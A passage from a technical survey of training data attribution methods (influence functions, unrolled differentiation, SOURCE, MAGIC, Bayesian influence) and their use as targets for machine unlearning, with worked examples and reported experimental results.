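One way to estimate the distribution of models trained without an example is to train a set of models on the full data, then shift each one by its estimated response to removing the example. Fifty trained models, for instance, give fifty approximate samples of what retraining without the example would produce. Each model's response can be estimated by unrolling the training run or by using influence functions.

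In a regression problem with one input, removing the training point with the largest Wasserstein influence changed the mean only modestly but made the models disagree much more. A different point had the largest effect on the mean. On MNIST, influence functions were used to pick images whose removal would reduce the variance without changing the mean much, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

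The rankings of random subsets also depended on the measure. The top tenth of subsets by mean shift and the top tenth by change in variance overlapped by 11 per cent on MNIST and 8 per cent on a dataset of concrete strength, about as much as expected by chance. Only unrolling ranked the subsets well by change in variance. Influence functions may find a few extreme cases, as in the MNIST test, without ranking ordinary subsets correctly.

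In the same paper, Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute the poor results for leave-one-out retraining to noise rather than a flaw in the method. They trained a network on the Concrete dataset, using unrelated seeds for the original and retrained models. For single runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. As the number of seeds per distribution rose into the hundreds, the correlation between the predicted and actual means approached 0.9.

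Their result could explain why K and Søgaard found almost no agreement between leave-one-out scores from different seeds, and why Nguyen and colleagues found none between the means of ten runs. The result shows that removing a single example had a predictable effect in one small regression network. Because the predictions came from unrolling, it does not directly test influence functions.

### Influence functions as the limit of unrolling

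Mlodozeniec and colleagues connect the two methods with a theorem. Let r be the response of the weights to lowering an example's weight. In a direction where the loss has curvature c and the example's gradient is g, one training step with learning rate η changes the response, on average over batches, to

r ← (1 − ηc) r + ηg

Each training step shrinks the old response r by an amount that depends on the curvature c, and the example adds a new push g. If c and g settle to fixed values with c positive, r approaches g/c, which is the influence function. LiSSA uses the same kind of update to compute the inverse-Hessian product, but here the update follows from training itself.

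In a real network, c and g change throughout training. The theorem shows that the response still converges to the influence function, plus a component in directions where the loss is exactly flat. The loss does not need to be convex or to have a single minimum. The remaining assumptions are still substantial:

- Training uses stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate that decays at a suitable speed and continues indefinitely, and both the weights and the response stay bounded.
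- The run approaches a local minimum, and does so quickly enough. At a saddle point, where some curvatures are negative, the response would be expected to diverge.
- The example's gradient is zero in flat directions. If c = 0 and g is not zero, the update adds ηg at every step and r never settles.
- The nonzero curvatures at the minima stay above some fixed positive value.

Real training runs stop after a limited number of steps, often use Adam, and end where the loss has near-zero curvature in many directions. The theorem therefore explains why influence functions can work in neural networks but does not guarantee that they will in a given one. The exponential drift that Schioppa and colleagues measured is consistent with the theorem, since drift can grow rapidly for part of a run and settle later.

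On the concrete data, the correlation between the changes predicted by unrolling and by influence functions reached about 0.9 late in training and was higher with smaller learning rates. Influence functions omit the component of the change in flat directions, which depends on the history of the run. In the networks that Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested, this component contributed almost nothing to the predicted outputs.

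A second theorem leaves out the training path and assumes that the final weights follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which weights with a lower loss are exponentially more likely. In the limit where all the probability falls on the global minima, the influence function gives the best match to the distribution for the changed loss among smooth ways of moving each set of weights by a small amount. This requires the example's loss to be the same at every global minimum of the training loss.

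These results show that, under the stated conditions, influence functions approximate the rate at which the result of a full training run changes with an example's weight, when the random choices stay the same. But this rate may not predict the effect of removing the example completely. In the two-weight model, the unrolled response of w₂ approaches zero as training continues, whatever the starting value, and the influence function is also zero at (1, 1). The two methods agree, as the theorem predicts, that w₂ should not change, but removing the second pair leaves w₂ at its random starting value. Averaging over seeds would not correct this error, because every seed gives the same wrong prediction.

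### Sampling weights near the trained model

Distributions can also replace the single point in the local question. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, sample many sets of weights around one trained model and examine how the losses vary together. The probability of drawing weights θ is proportional to

exp( −[L(z₁, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)] − (γ/2) ‖θ − θ*‖² )

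where θ* are the trained weights and γ controls how close to them the samples stay. The influence of an example z on an output φ is the rate at which the average of φ over these samples changes as the example's weight rises. Differentiating the average gives

influence = −( E[φ · L(z)] − E[φ] · E[L(z)] )

which is minus the covariance of φ and the example's loss. If nearby weights that do badly on a training example also tend to do badly on a test example, the covariance is positive, and giving the training example more weight lowers the average test loss. The calculation doesn't involve a Hessian.

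If the loss is close to quadratic around a minimum, the samples are approximately Gaussian and the leading term of the covariance is the damped influence function. The loss here is a sum rather than an average, so γ corresponds to N times the damping constant λ. The covariance also has terms that the influence function omits, which can matter for examples the model has already fitted.

In the two-weight model at (1, 1) with γ = 1, the influence function gives the second pair a score of zero for its own loss because its gradient is zero. The covariance gives −0.125, since a higher weight on the pair would keep the samples of w₂ closer to 1 and so lower the average loss. If the training set contains the first pair twice, each copy's score for that pair's loss is about −0.056, because the other copy already keeps the samples of w₁ close to 1. The Bayesian version therefore distinguishes a memorised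 example from a redundant one, which the ordinary formula could not do. But it is still local, because completely removing the second pair would spread the samples of w₂ out around 1, whereas in a cold start their average would be at the starting value.

Kreer and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise and a pull toward θ* to ordinary training steps. When they tested the scores against retraining with a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the LDS was about the same as for EK-FAC, slightly higher on small subsets of the data and slightly lower on large ones. EK-FAC was about five times faster. In fine-tuning a language model with 14 million weights, the Bayesian scores did worse than EK-FAC. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling. On their largest language models, the sampling method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC,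 but they did not check those scores against retraining.

Inaccurate sampling can bias the result, and γ is part of the target's definition, as λ is for the PBRF. Kreer and colleagues describe their method as a special case of distributional attribution that measures the shift in the mean. This is mathematically correct, but their distribution covers the neighbourhood of one model rather than the models that different seeds would produce. Its spread therefore does not indicate how much retrained models would disagree.

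Later work uses it as a local tool. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes the sampling as a way to probe a specific trained model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) computes the scores at successive checkpoints, each with its own neighbourhood, and interprets them as separate local comparisons rather than as an example's effect over the whole run.

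## Can attribution follow the whole training run instead?

The influence function, the PBRF and further training all describe how a model responds at its finished weights, so they can miss effects from earlier in the run. In the two-weight model, the second pair raised w₂ from 0 to 1, and its gradient was then zero. In a larger network, an early example may have determined which of many equally good solutions the run reached. An example may also belong to an earlier stage of training, as when a company pretrains a model on web text and later fine-tunes it on conversations.

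Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, point out that influence functions cannot separate the stages of a training run. Applying the formula to the pooled data from all stages assumes that the final weights are optimal for all of it. This may be false, because models often get worse on earlier data when they train on something new (catastrophic forgetting). Unrolling does not need this assumption, because it follows the effect of a small change in the data through every update of the run.

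### A push and what later steps do to it

Suppose training uses plain gradient descent with learning rate η, and the weight of example z is lower by ε throughout the run. Each update becomes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η [∇J(θₜ) − ε ∇L(z, θₜ)]

Let rₜ be the rate at which the weights after t steps change with ε. At the start r₀ = 0, because the initial weights do not depend on the data. Differentiating the update at ε = 0 gives

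rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) rₜ + ηgₜ

Here I is the identity matrix, Hₜ is the Hessian at step t and gₜ is the example's gradient at that step. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used the same rule, averaged over batches, to show when the response converges to the influence function. Written out for a run of three steps, it gives

r₃ = (I − ηH₂)(I − ηH₁) ηg₀ + (I − ηH₂) ηg₁ + ηg₂

The example pushes the weights by ηg at each step, and every later step multiplies that push by a factor that depends on the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1, a push of size 1 shrinks to about 0.00003 after 100 steps in a direction with curvature 1. It is still 0.99 if the curvature is 0.001, and it grows to 1.65 if the curvature is −0.05. An early example can therefore have a lasting effect in flat directions and a growing effect where the curvature is negative. In batch training, the example adds a push only at the steps whose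 batch contains it.

The derivation does not assume that training has converged or that the loss has a single minimum, and it needs no inverse Hessian. It also accounts for the learning rate at each step and the order of the data.

### The term missing from TracIn

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the training path with less computation. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes the TracIn score as a sum of dot products between the training and test gradients at saved checkpoints, each multiplied by the learning rate.

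Schioppa and colleagues showed what this sum leaves out. Their Theorem 2 adds up the changes in r over the whole run. With the sign convention used here, for three steps it is

r₃ = (ηg₀ + ηg₁ + ηg₂) − (ηH₁r₁ + ηH₂r₂)

TracIn contains only the first bracket. The second describes how the change made by earlier updates affects later ones. Without it, a push at step 10 counts as much as an equal push at the last step. From the first bracket alone, we would also expect the response to grow in proportion to the number of steps when the learning rate is constant, but Schioppa and colleagues found that the weights moved apart faster than that.

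The two-weight model shows when the missing term matters. In this example, the training set contains the first pair twice and the second pair once, and training starts from (0, 0) and runs for 20 steps with a step size of 0.75. The table gives the change in the prediction for the removed pair's input.

| Example removed | Actual rerun | TracIn's sum over all steps | Unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second pair | −0.997 | −0.997 | −0.021 |
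| One copy of the first pair | −0.003 | −0.500 | 0.000 |

TracIn's estimate for the duplicate is wrong because the other copy makes up for the missing updates, and only the second bracket accounts for that. The estimate for the second pair is correct because no other example trains w₂, so removing the pair removes exactly the updates in the sum.

Unrolling has the opposite problem, as its response for the second pair is almost zero after 20 steps. Following the whole run therefore does not by itself reveal a memorised example any better than the influence function does.

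### SOURCE

Exact unrolling usually requires storing the weights from every step, which takes too much memory for a large model. Bae and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no one who had applied it to a model with more than 300,000 weights. Some researchers unrolled only the last epoch of larger models, but this leaves out early training, the part that makes unrolling attractive.

Their method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and treats the average curvature, gradient and learning rate as constant within each. Consider a segment of K steps with learning rate η, in a direction with curvature c, where the example's average gradient is g. Two quantities summarise it:

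S = e^(−ηKc)

R = (1 − e^(−ηKc)) g / c

S is the fraction of any earlier response that survives the segment, and R is the response that the example adds during it. For a run with three segments, the estimated change in the weights after removing the example from N is

(1/N) · (S₃S₂R₁ + S₃R₂ + R₃)

In a network, S becomes a matrix and R a vector, and multiplying the result by the test gradient gives the score. If the model trained on one dataset and then another, an example from the first has an effect of S₂R₁/N₁, where N₁ is the size of that first dataset.

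In a segment with ηK = 10, almost nothing survives from earlier segments where the curvature is 1 (S = 0.00005), and R equals g, which is the undamped influence function. Where the curvature is 0.001, S is 0.99 and R is 9.95g, close to the 10g that the example would add if the loss were flat. A damped influence function with λ = 1/(ηK) = 0.1 gives 0.91g and 9.90g in the same two directions. With a single segment, SOURCE is therefore approximately an influence function with damping set by the length of training. This is one way to choose the amount of damping, which the PBRF leaves open.

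The method approximates the average effect over random batch orders from a fixed starting point. It also treats the gradients and curvature at different steps as statistically independent, which is false because each step starts from the weights the last one produced. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints and three segments in most of their experiments, with EK-FAC for the curvature. This takes about six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function, or about three times as much in a variant that averages the weights within each segment.

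When each method used one trained model, SOURCE had a higher linear datamodeling score (LDS) than influence functions, TracIn and other methods on nearly every task. With scores averaged over ten models, SOURCE was ahead on every task except CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9. Every method did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example.

Two further tests matter more for the objection to final weights. In one, Bae and colleagues corrupted the targets or labels of some examples in concrete-strength data and FashionMNIST, then trained networks for only three epochs. SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn, although they had done better on models closer to convergence. In the other, they trained networks on one set of images and then on a different one, such as digits rotated by different angles, and tested how well each method attributed the final model's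 behaviour to the first set. SOURCE typically did better with a single model than the other methods did with ten.

The second comparison is somewhat lopsided, because influence functions cannot separate the stages and had to treat the two datasets as one, but the test was meant to expose that limitation. Bae and colleagues also removed the examples each method ranked as most helpful for a correct prediction and retrained. Removing the examples ranked highest by SOURCE produced more errors. This is useful evidence because LDS tests only random removals.

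### MAGIC and the fixed-seed rerun

SOURCE approximates an average over training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom instead designed MAGIC to predict a fixed-seed rerun, in which the model's initial weights and the data order stay the same and only the weights on the training examples change. Noise between seeds therefore doesn't limit how accurate its predictions can be.

MAGIC computes the exact unrolled derivative by working backward through the training run. The forward rule follows one training example at a time, so scoring 50,000 images would take 50,000 passes. The backward version starts with v, the gradient of the chosen output at the final weights. At the last step, the dot product of ηg and v gives the contribution of each example in that batch. Multiplying v by (I − ηH) carries it back one step, where the same dot product gives the contributions of the previous batch. Repeating this to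 the start of the run scores every training example for one output in a single backward pass. For optimisers such as Adam, the calculation also follows the optimiser's running averages. TracIn takes similar dot products but uses the test gradient at each checkpoint in place of v.

The backward pass needs the weights from each training step in reverse order. An algorithm called REPLAY saves a few checkpoints and recovers the weights in between by repeating the training steps from the nearest earlier checkpoint. *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to imitation learning, describes this procedure. Ilyas and Engstrom say that attributing one output takes, in practice, three to five times as much compute as training the model.

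An exact derivative is useful only if the final model changes smoothly with the data weights. If doubling a small change in an example's weight does not roughly double the effect, no linear prediction will work. Many standard training procedures are not smooth enough, and finding a smoother version can take some work. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start attribution from the resulting model. The scores then don't measure the effect of the data used in those first steps, which is a serious omission for anyone who wants to know how early examples shaped the model.

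Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, repeated the run with the same seed, and compared the test losses with MAGIC's predictions. With 1 per cent removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, against 0.25 for the best earlier methods. It was 0.97 for instruction tuning, or training to follow requests, of Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, where the other methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the change in loss, while the earlier methods were off by a factor of at least ten. Its accuracy fell as they removed more data, up to 20 per cent, because its linear prediction moves further from the true loss.

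The 0.25 may understate how well the earlier methods do on their own target. The baselines were EK-FAC and TRAK; TRAK compresses gradients by random projection and combines scores from several models. Neither method aims to predict the outcome of a single run with a particular seed. Some of the gap therefore comes from this difference in target, but the LDS figures do not show how much.

A later replication in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, which shares an author with MAGIC, gave slightly lower figures for the image model. The exact scores for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 had an LDS of 0.91 with 1 per cent of the data removed and 0.78 with 5 per cent removed. For a 92-million-weight language model fine-tuned on short stories, the LDS was above 0.99 in both cases.

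Random removals are also a favourable test. Gunn (2026) objects in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* that they may reveal little about the effect of removing many closely related examples, which is often what people care about. A random 1 per cent of the data seldom includes every example that supports a particular prediction. In the two-weight model, MAGIC would give the second pair a score close to zero, as unrolling did in the table.

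### Many queries from one set of replays

MAGIC takes about 15 minutes on one GPU to attribute the loss on one CIFAR-10 test image, so 1,000 images would take more than ten days. EK-FAC and TRAK are 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for one image, but their running time barely changes with the number of images.

Sketching reduces computation by using one backward pass for many outputs. Differentiation is linear, so a pass that starts from a weighted sum of several test gradients produces the same weighted sum of their scores. The method runs a limited number of these passes, called replays, and estimates each test example's scores from the combinations. This works best when many test examples depend on the training data in similar ways. Each replay also requires an extra forward pass to work out how much of each combination belongs to each test example.

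The table gives the LDS for 500 test examples with 1 per cent of the training data removed. SPELL is the paper's method for choosing the combinations. The next column gives the LDS from using the same number of replays on individual test examples and estimating the rest from those.

| Model | Replays | SPELL | Individual test examples | Exact scores, 500 replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
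| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| Language model, short stories | 50 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.995 |
| Language model, short stories | 100 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.995 |

SPELL makes better use of a fixed budget, but with a fifth of the replays it reaches only about half the accuracy of the exact scores. A second method, MAGE, reproduces the full table of scores more closely. On CIFAR-10 with 100 replays, its relative error was 0.16, against 0.78 for SPELL, but its LDS was only 0.34. Relative error gives most weight to test examples with large influence scores, while the LDS weights all test examples equally. An engineer who needs accurate scores for a few important outputs might therefore prefer MAGE despite its lower LDS.

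Gunn's method changes the weights of all the training examples at once, in a random direction, and carries a polynomial instead of a number through each arithmetic operation in training. The polynomial's coefficients contain the linear effect of the change and the higher-order effects. By repeating this in many directions, he can estimate how removing any small set of examples would affect any output, including outputs chosen after training. Halving the error takes about four times as much computation and storage.

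In the model with the duplicated first pair, the first-order estimate for removing the second pair was −0.021, while the true change was −0.997. A fifth-order estimate gave −0.614 and a tenth-order estimate −0.993, so higher-order estimates can recover the effect of a memorised example. But longer runs need more terms, about a hundred after 400 steps. Gunn's guarantee requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly, a condition he calls stability, and memorised examples of this kind would violate it in long runs. He tested the condition only in a small set of experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model, so it is unclear how often large models meet it.

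### A complete pretraining run

The tests of MAGIC on language models began from pretrained weights, so they covered only the last stage of training. *MathaMAGICal* describes a test on pretraining. The researchers trained language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. They scored each 512-token block of this data by its effect on arithmetic problems that combined operations in a way the models had not seen in training.

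The backward pass failed for a model with 86 million weights. The vector v grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent at each step, and over 30,518 steps it became too large for the computer to represent, which left 44.7 per cent of the scores without a finite value. Growth of 0.5 per cent a step multiplies a number by about 150 over 1,000 steps and by more than 10²¹ over 10,000. Since the pass starts at the end of training, the missing scores belong to the earliest part of the run. This growth is the same exponential drift that Schioppa and colleagues measured between neighbouring runs, traced backward through training.

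Limiting the size of v made all the scores finite, but they were still inaccurate. The LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each figure came from only 12 retrained models, so the test could not distinguish a weak relationship from none, but it did rule out anything close to the ResNet-9's 0.96.

Attribution worked much better over short stretches of the same kind of training. In a larger, 152-million-weight model, the researchers attributed four windows of 100 steps, each starting from a saved checkpoint. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three. The lowest value came from the window in which the model began to solve the problems. In the smaller model, a 400-step window had an LDS of −0.08, but the longer windows also used smaller batches, so the number of steps may not be the only cause.

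Attribution over a window of training misses the effects of earlier data. In another experiment, the researchers pretrained one model on code and another on web text, then trained both on the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of 200 test problems, and the other solved 26. Attribution within the arithmetic phase was very accurate for both models, with an LDS above 0.99, but it could not trace the difference in scores to the earlier data. The objection to final weights therefore also applies, in a weaker form, to short windows.

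### Influence at different stages of training

A score that is correct for one window may not apply to the next. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks learn in stages and that the influence of one example on another can change sign from one stage to another. The paper tracks these changes by computing the Bayesian influence function at successive checkpoints.

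Suppose the model is moving from one solution to another, and a fraction p of the sampled weights lies near the first. The covariance of two examples' losses then has an extra term, p(1 − p)ab, where a and b are the differences between the two solutions in the first and second example's average loss. At p = 0.5 the term is 0.25ab, and at p = 0.95 it is about 0.05ab. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of a transition, especially between examples whose average losses differ most between the two solutions.

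Lee and colleagues tested this in a two-layer linear network that learned the features of animals and plants. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then one mammal from another. Giving the dog example more weight helped the network learn about the sparrow in the first stage, because both are animals, but hurt in the second stage, when the network had to tell mammals from birds. Leave-one-out retraining, with the loss recorded throughout the run, showed a similar pattern.

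They also removed examples only during short periods of training, and the effect was largest when the removal coincided with the peak in the influence score. This tests the claim about timing better than a comparison of final models does, but they ran it on a small network whose stages they already understood. In language models, they found sudden changes in influence between tokens with structural roles, such as delimiters, at points where earlier work had identified transitions.

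In the arithmetic experiments, the makeup of the most helpful training data also changed between stages. Before the model could solve the test problems, worked examples in the same format as the test were the most overrepresented among the 5 per cent of blocks with the most helpful scores. As the skill emerged, simple facts such as "88 * 2 = 176" became the most overrepresented. Both types were also overrepresented among the most harmful blocks, and their average scores were close to zero.

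When the researchers deleted all the worked examples from eight epochs of further training, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 after they deleted an equal amount of random data. Adding up those scores would have suggested that worked examples hardly mattered as a group, but the scores measured small changes at the level of single blocks, while the deletion removed an entire type of data over a much longer period. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) likewise treat removing a document, changing its weight and changing the mixture of data as separate questions, and warn against using an estimate for one to answer another.

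### Is retraining still a hopeless target?

MAGIC's results are strong evidence that gradients can predict retraining in neural networks. For a ResNet-9 trained with a smooth procedure, a first-order prediction of a full rerun was nearly perfect when small random sets of training examples were removed. The drift that Schioppa and colleagues measured depends on the training procedure. The low correlations in earlier studies therefore reflect some mix of poor estimators, noise between seeds and training procedures that are hard to predict.

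This success depends on conditions that people cannot always accept. Gunn notes that keeping the error small usually requires significant changes to the training procedure. An engineer can make these changes before training a new model, but scores for the smoother procedure do not explain a model already trained in the ordinary way. The calculation also requires the original data, the batch order and a repeatable training run, so an investigator who has only the final model cannot do it.

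A fixed-seed answer may also be too specific. In the arithmetic experiments, the rankings of individual blocks from different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09, even though each ranking could accurately predict reruns of its own window. Such a ranking can help explain why this model behaves as it does, but it is almost no use for predicting which blocks would matter in the next run. The patterns for types of data did carry over between runs. Averaging exact scores over many seeds would estimate the expected retraining effect, as Ilyas and Engstrom point out, but each seed requires another training run and another backward pass for every output.

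For the largest models, even one such pass is impractical. Attributing a single output could take three to five times the compute used for pretraining, and the numbers might not stay finite. The accurate pretraining results cover only models of up to 152 million weights and windows of up to 100 steps, whereas Grosse and colleagues computed the local response of a model more than 300 times as large.

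## Which target does unlearning need?

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that certain training data no longer affects it. Much of the early research responded to privacy rules such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, under which people can ask a company to delete their data even after a model has been trained on it. An engineer who wants to undo the data's effect must first decide whether that effect is the difference between the current model and one retrained without the data, or how the current weights would shift if the data counted slightly less in training.

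### Exact and approximate unlearning

Researchers call the data to remove the forget set and the remaining data the retain set. Retraining from scratch on the retain set certainly removes the forget set's influence. An unlearning procedure starts from the existing model instead, and it is exact if the distribution of models it produces is identical to the distribution produced by retraining on the retain set. The definition compares distributions because retraining with a different seed gives different weights.

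Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. For every set T of possible models,

P(unlearned model in T) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in T) + δ

and the same inequality must hold with the two models swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the less an observer with full access to the weights can learn about whether the forget set was ever in the training data.

This makes retraining the standard by definition, but closeness to a single retrained model proves little. If w₂ in the two-weight model starts at a random value, retraining without the second pair leaves it there, so each seed gives a different model. A procedure that always returns the result of one such run matches that run but still fails the definition. Different datasets can also lead to the same weights. If the training set contains the first pair twice, training with or without one copy ends at (1, 1), so an auditor who finds those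 weights can't tell whether the company ever used the copy. The guarantee therefore has to describe the procedure rather than the weights.

An unlearned model can be very close to the retrained model and still show that the deleted data was used in training. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives an example much like the two-weight model, in which each weight depends on a single training example. If training starts from zero, a weight is nonzero only if its example was in the data. An unlearning method that shrinks w₂ from 1 to 0.001 gets very close to the retrained value of 0, but anyone who sees that weight can still tell that the second pair was in the data.

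### A guarantee from a Newton step

Guo and colleagues proved that a fast update can meet the approximate definition for linear classifiers with a convex loss and a squared penalty. They call this certified removal. To remove an example, they take one Newton step from the trained weights θ*:

θ* + H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the removed example's loss, including its share of the penalty, and H is the Hessian of the summed loss on the remaining data. This is the influence function with the correction Pregibon used for logistic regression. The step is exact for any squared-error loss of this kind, as for the mean, because the curvature doesn't depend on the weights.

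For logistic regression the curvature does change, so the step lands only near the new minimum, leaving a small slope u. Guo and colleagues proved that if every input has length at most 1, u is no larger than 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where λ is the strength of the penalty and n the number of examples. Since u could reveal something about the removed example, they hide it by adding a random tilt b · θ to the loss during training. Weights with a leftover slope u under tilt b are the exact minimum under tilt b − u, and if u is small compared with the usual size of b, the two tilts are almost equally likely. Each removal uses up part of a fixed budget for leftover slopes, and the engineer retrains from scratch when the budget runs out.

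They tested this on photographs of ten types of scene, with 100,000 images per class and ε = 1. Supporting more than 10,000 removals lowered accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent. One removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. On handwritten digits, the images that needed the largest update were oddly shaped 3s and 8s, while typical digits needed almost no update.

Guo and colleagues classified the scene photographs using features from a deep network, but they assumed that this network had been trained only on public data that nobody would ask to remove. They state that their method doesn't support non-convex losses. The proof requires a single minimum, so that the Newton step and retraining have the same target. In the two-weight model without weight decay, H has no inverse, and even with damping the step would leave w₂ at 1.

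When the feature network has also learned from private data, one alternative is to train it with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect a model. On house-number photographs with ε of about 0.1, a linear layer that supports data removal, trained on top of such a network, reached 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 22.7 per cent for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

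A single Newton step may not be enough for unlearning, even in convex models. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that when a model has very many features, certifying the removal of one example after a single step requires so much noise that the noise damages the rest of the model. The required noise shrinks like 1/√n after one step and like 1/n after two. This fits Rubinstein and Hopkins's finding that influence functions are least accurate when a model has many features per example.

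### The case for a local edit

Retraining a large language model for each deletion request would be prohibitively expensive, and the original pipeline or records of the data may be gone. Most unlearning methods for neural networks therefore fine-tune the trained model to raise the loss on the forget set while preserving the model's behaviour on the retain set.

Bae and colleagues' PBRF objective has the same two parts, plus the damping penalty. A damped influence-function step therefore approximates a common kind of unlearning with little compute. The local target also suits an operator who is happy with the rest of a model's behavior, because retraining with a new seed can change answers unrelated to the forget set.

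*Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) calls the usual choice of reference "somewhat arbitrary", since any useful distribution of models that does not depend on the forget set would do. For example, a company could compare its unlearned model with one trained without the forget set by a different algorithm. But the PBRF doesn't qualify, because it is defined around weights that the forget set helped to produce.

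### Why raising the loss misses the mark

The main weakness of the local objective is that it doesn't specify how far the loss on a forgotten example should rise. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem. Suppose w₂ in the two-weight model is 0.99 and an engineer applies gradient ascent to the second pair's loss with a step size of one half. Each step multiplies the distance between w₂ and 1 by 1.5, so w₂ is 0.14 after 11 steps, −0.30 after 12 and about −32 after 20. Retraining from zero without the second pair would leave w₂ at 0. The engineer should therefore stop after 11 or 12 steps, but can't know this without the retrained model.

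In the PBRF, the damping λ acts like the stopping time. When λ was too small in the two-weight model, w₂ moved far past its retrained value.

For many examples, unlearning should hardly raise the loss. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, point out that a retrained model often predicts forgotten examples correctly because it has learned from similar ones. If the model has not memorised any of the examples in the forget set, unlearning should leave it nearly unchanged. Pushing up the loss on a typical photograph of a cat makes the model worse than one that never saw the photograph, and the unusually high loss could reveal that someone had asked for the photograph's removal.

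Training for longer on the retain set has the opposite problem. Georgiev and colleagues fitted a linear model with 400 weights to 100 examples, using a squared penalty, then removed five examples. Less than 0.01 per cent of the required change in the weights lay in directions that the retained examples could affect. In the other directions, gradient descent on the retain set made progress only through the penalty, as with w₂ in the two-weight model with weight decay. Adding gradient ascent on the removed examples gave quick progress at first but then moved the weights away from the right answer. With a penalty 100 times as strong, ordinary gradient descent worked well.

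### Unlearning guided by datamodels

Georgiev and colleagues use attribution to find the missing targets. They first tested how well fine-tuning works when the targets are known. In this test, called oracle matching, they fine-tuned the trained model to reproduce a retrained model's outputs on the forget set and on a sample of the retain set. They used a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on a 17-class subset of ImageNet.

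The evaluation compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones. For each image, it estimated the distribution of the margin (how strongly a model favours the correct class over the others) in each group. The KLoM score measures the difference between the two distributions and is 0 when they are identical. An earlier test checks whether an attacker can tell forgotten images from images the model never trained on. A model that guesses at random would pass that test but get a poor KLoM score.

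Oracle matching came close to the retrained models with less than 5 per cent of the compute of full retraining. Partial retraining needed more than 60 per cent to do as well on the forget set. These networks therefore have weights near the trained ones that behave much like a model that never saw the data. Unlearning can start from the existing model, as long as the engineer knows what a retrained model would have predicted.

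In practice nobody has the retrained outputs, so Georgiev and colleagues predicted them with datamodels, linear regressions fitted to the outputs of models trained on random subsets of the data. For each input, they subtracted the coefficients of the forgotten examples from the trained model's output and fine-tuned toward the result. In the two-weight model, the second pair's coefficient for its own prediction is 1, so the target is 1 − 1 = 0, as retraining would give. If the first pair is duplicated, each copy's coefficient is 0.5, so forgetting one copy gives a target of 0.5, when retraining would give 1. This kind of error may be one reason why shrinking the coefficients by about a tenth slightly improved their results.

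The method, datamodel matching, did about as well as oracle matching, while earlier methods often scored worse than leaving the model unchanged. It was less accurate for some images in the retain set, probably because the fine-tuning undid some of the original overfitting. The compute figures leave out fitting the datamodels, which Georgiev and colleagues treat as a one-time computation spread over many deletion requests. On CIFAR-10, they tried between 1,000 and 40,000 training runs to fit the datamodels. Using TRAK instead of the regressions took about a thousandth of the compute, and the unlearning was worse but still better than with earlier methods.

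Another test shows why random forget sets are too easy. To unlearn a random set of images, it was enough to use each image's effect on its own prediction. This worked less well for sets of related images, because removing one image also changes the predictions for the others. Real deletion requests usually cover related data, such as everything one person uploaded.

### Is retraining the right standard for language models?

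Georgiev and colleagues tested only image classifiers with few classes, and they expect extending the method to language models to need further techniques to keep the computation manageable. Work on language models often drops the retrained reference altogether. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that this work should not use the term "machine unlearning", which they reserve for matching a model retrained without a specified forget set. They reviewed four widely used benchmarks:

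| Benchmark | What it measures | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Probability of the correct answer relative to wrong ones | Yes, with a statistical test |
| MUSE | Recall of text and facts, privacy leakage and other criteria | For privacy leakage, but not for recall |
| RWKU | Recall of real-world knowledge, including under adversarial questions | No |
| WMDP | Accuracy on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions | No |

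Some later papers that use TOFU leave out its retrained model and count a failure to reproduce the answer as success. A model that refuses every question would do very well on such a test. Yoon and colleagues cite evidence that the knowledge often remains in the model after unlearning. Paraphrased or multilingual questions can bring it back, as can a little further fine-tuning or quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits.

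The strongest example in favour of retraining concerns a skill. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission and must later make the model unlearn them. The model might refuse every question from those traces and still solve other problems better because of them. Retraining without the traces would remove that advantage, but a local edit designed to preserve all other behaviour would keep it.

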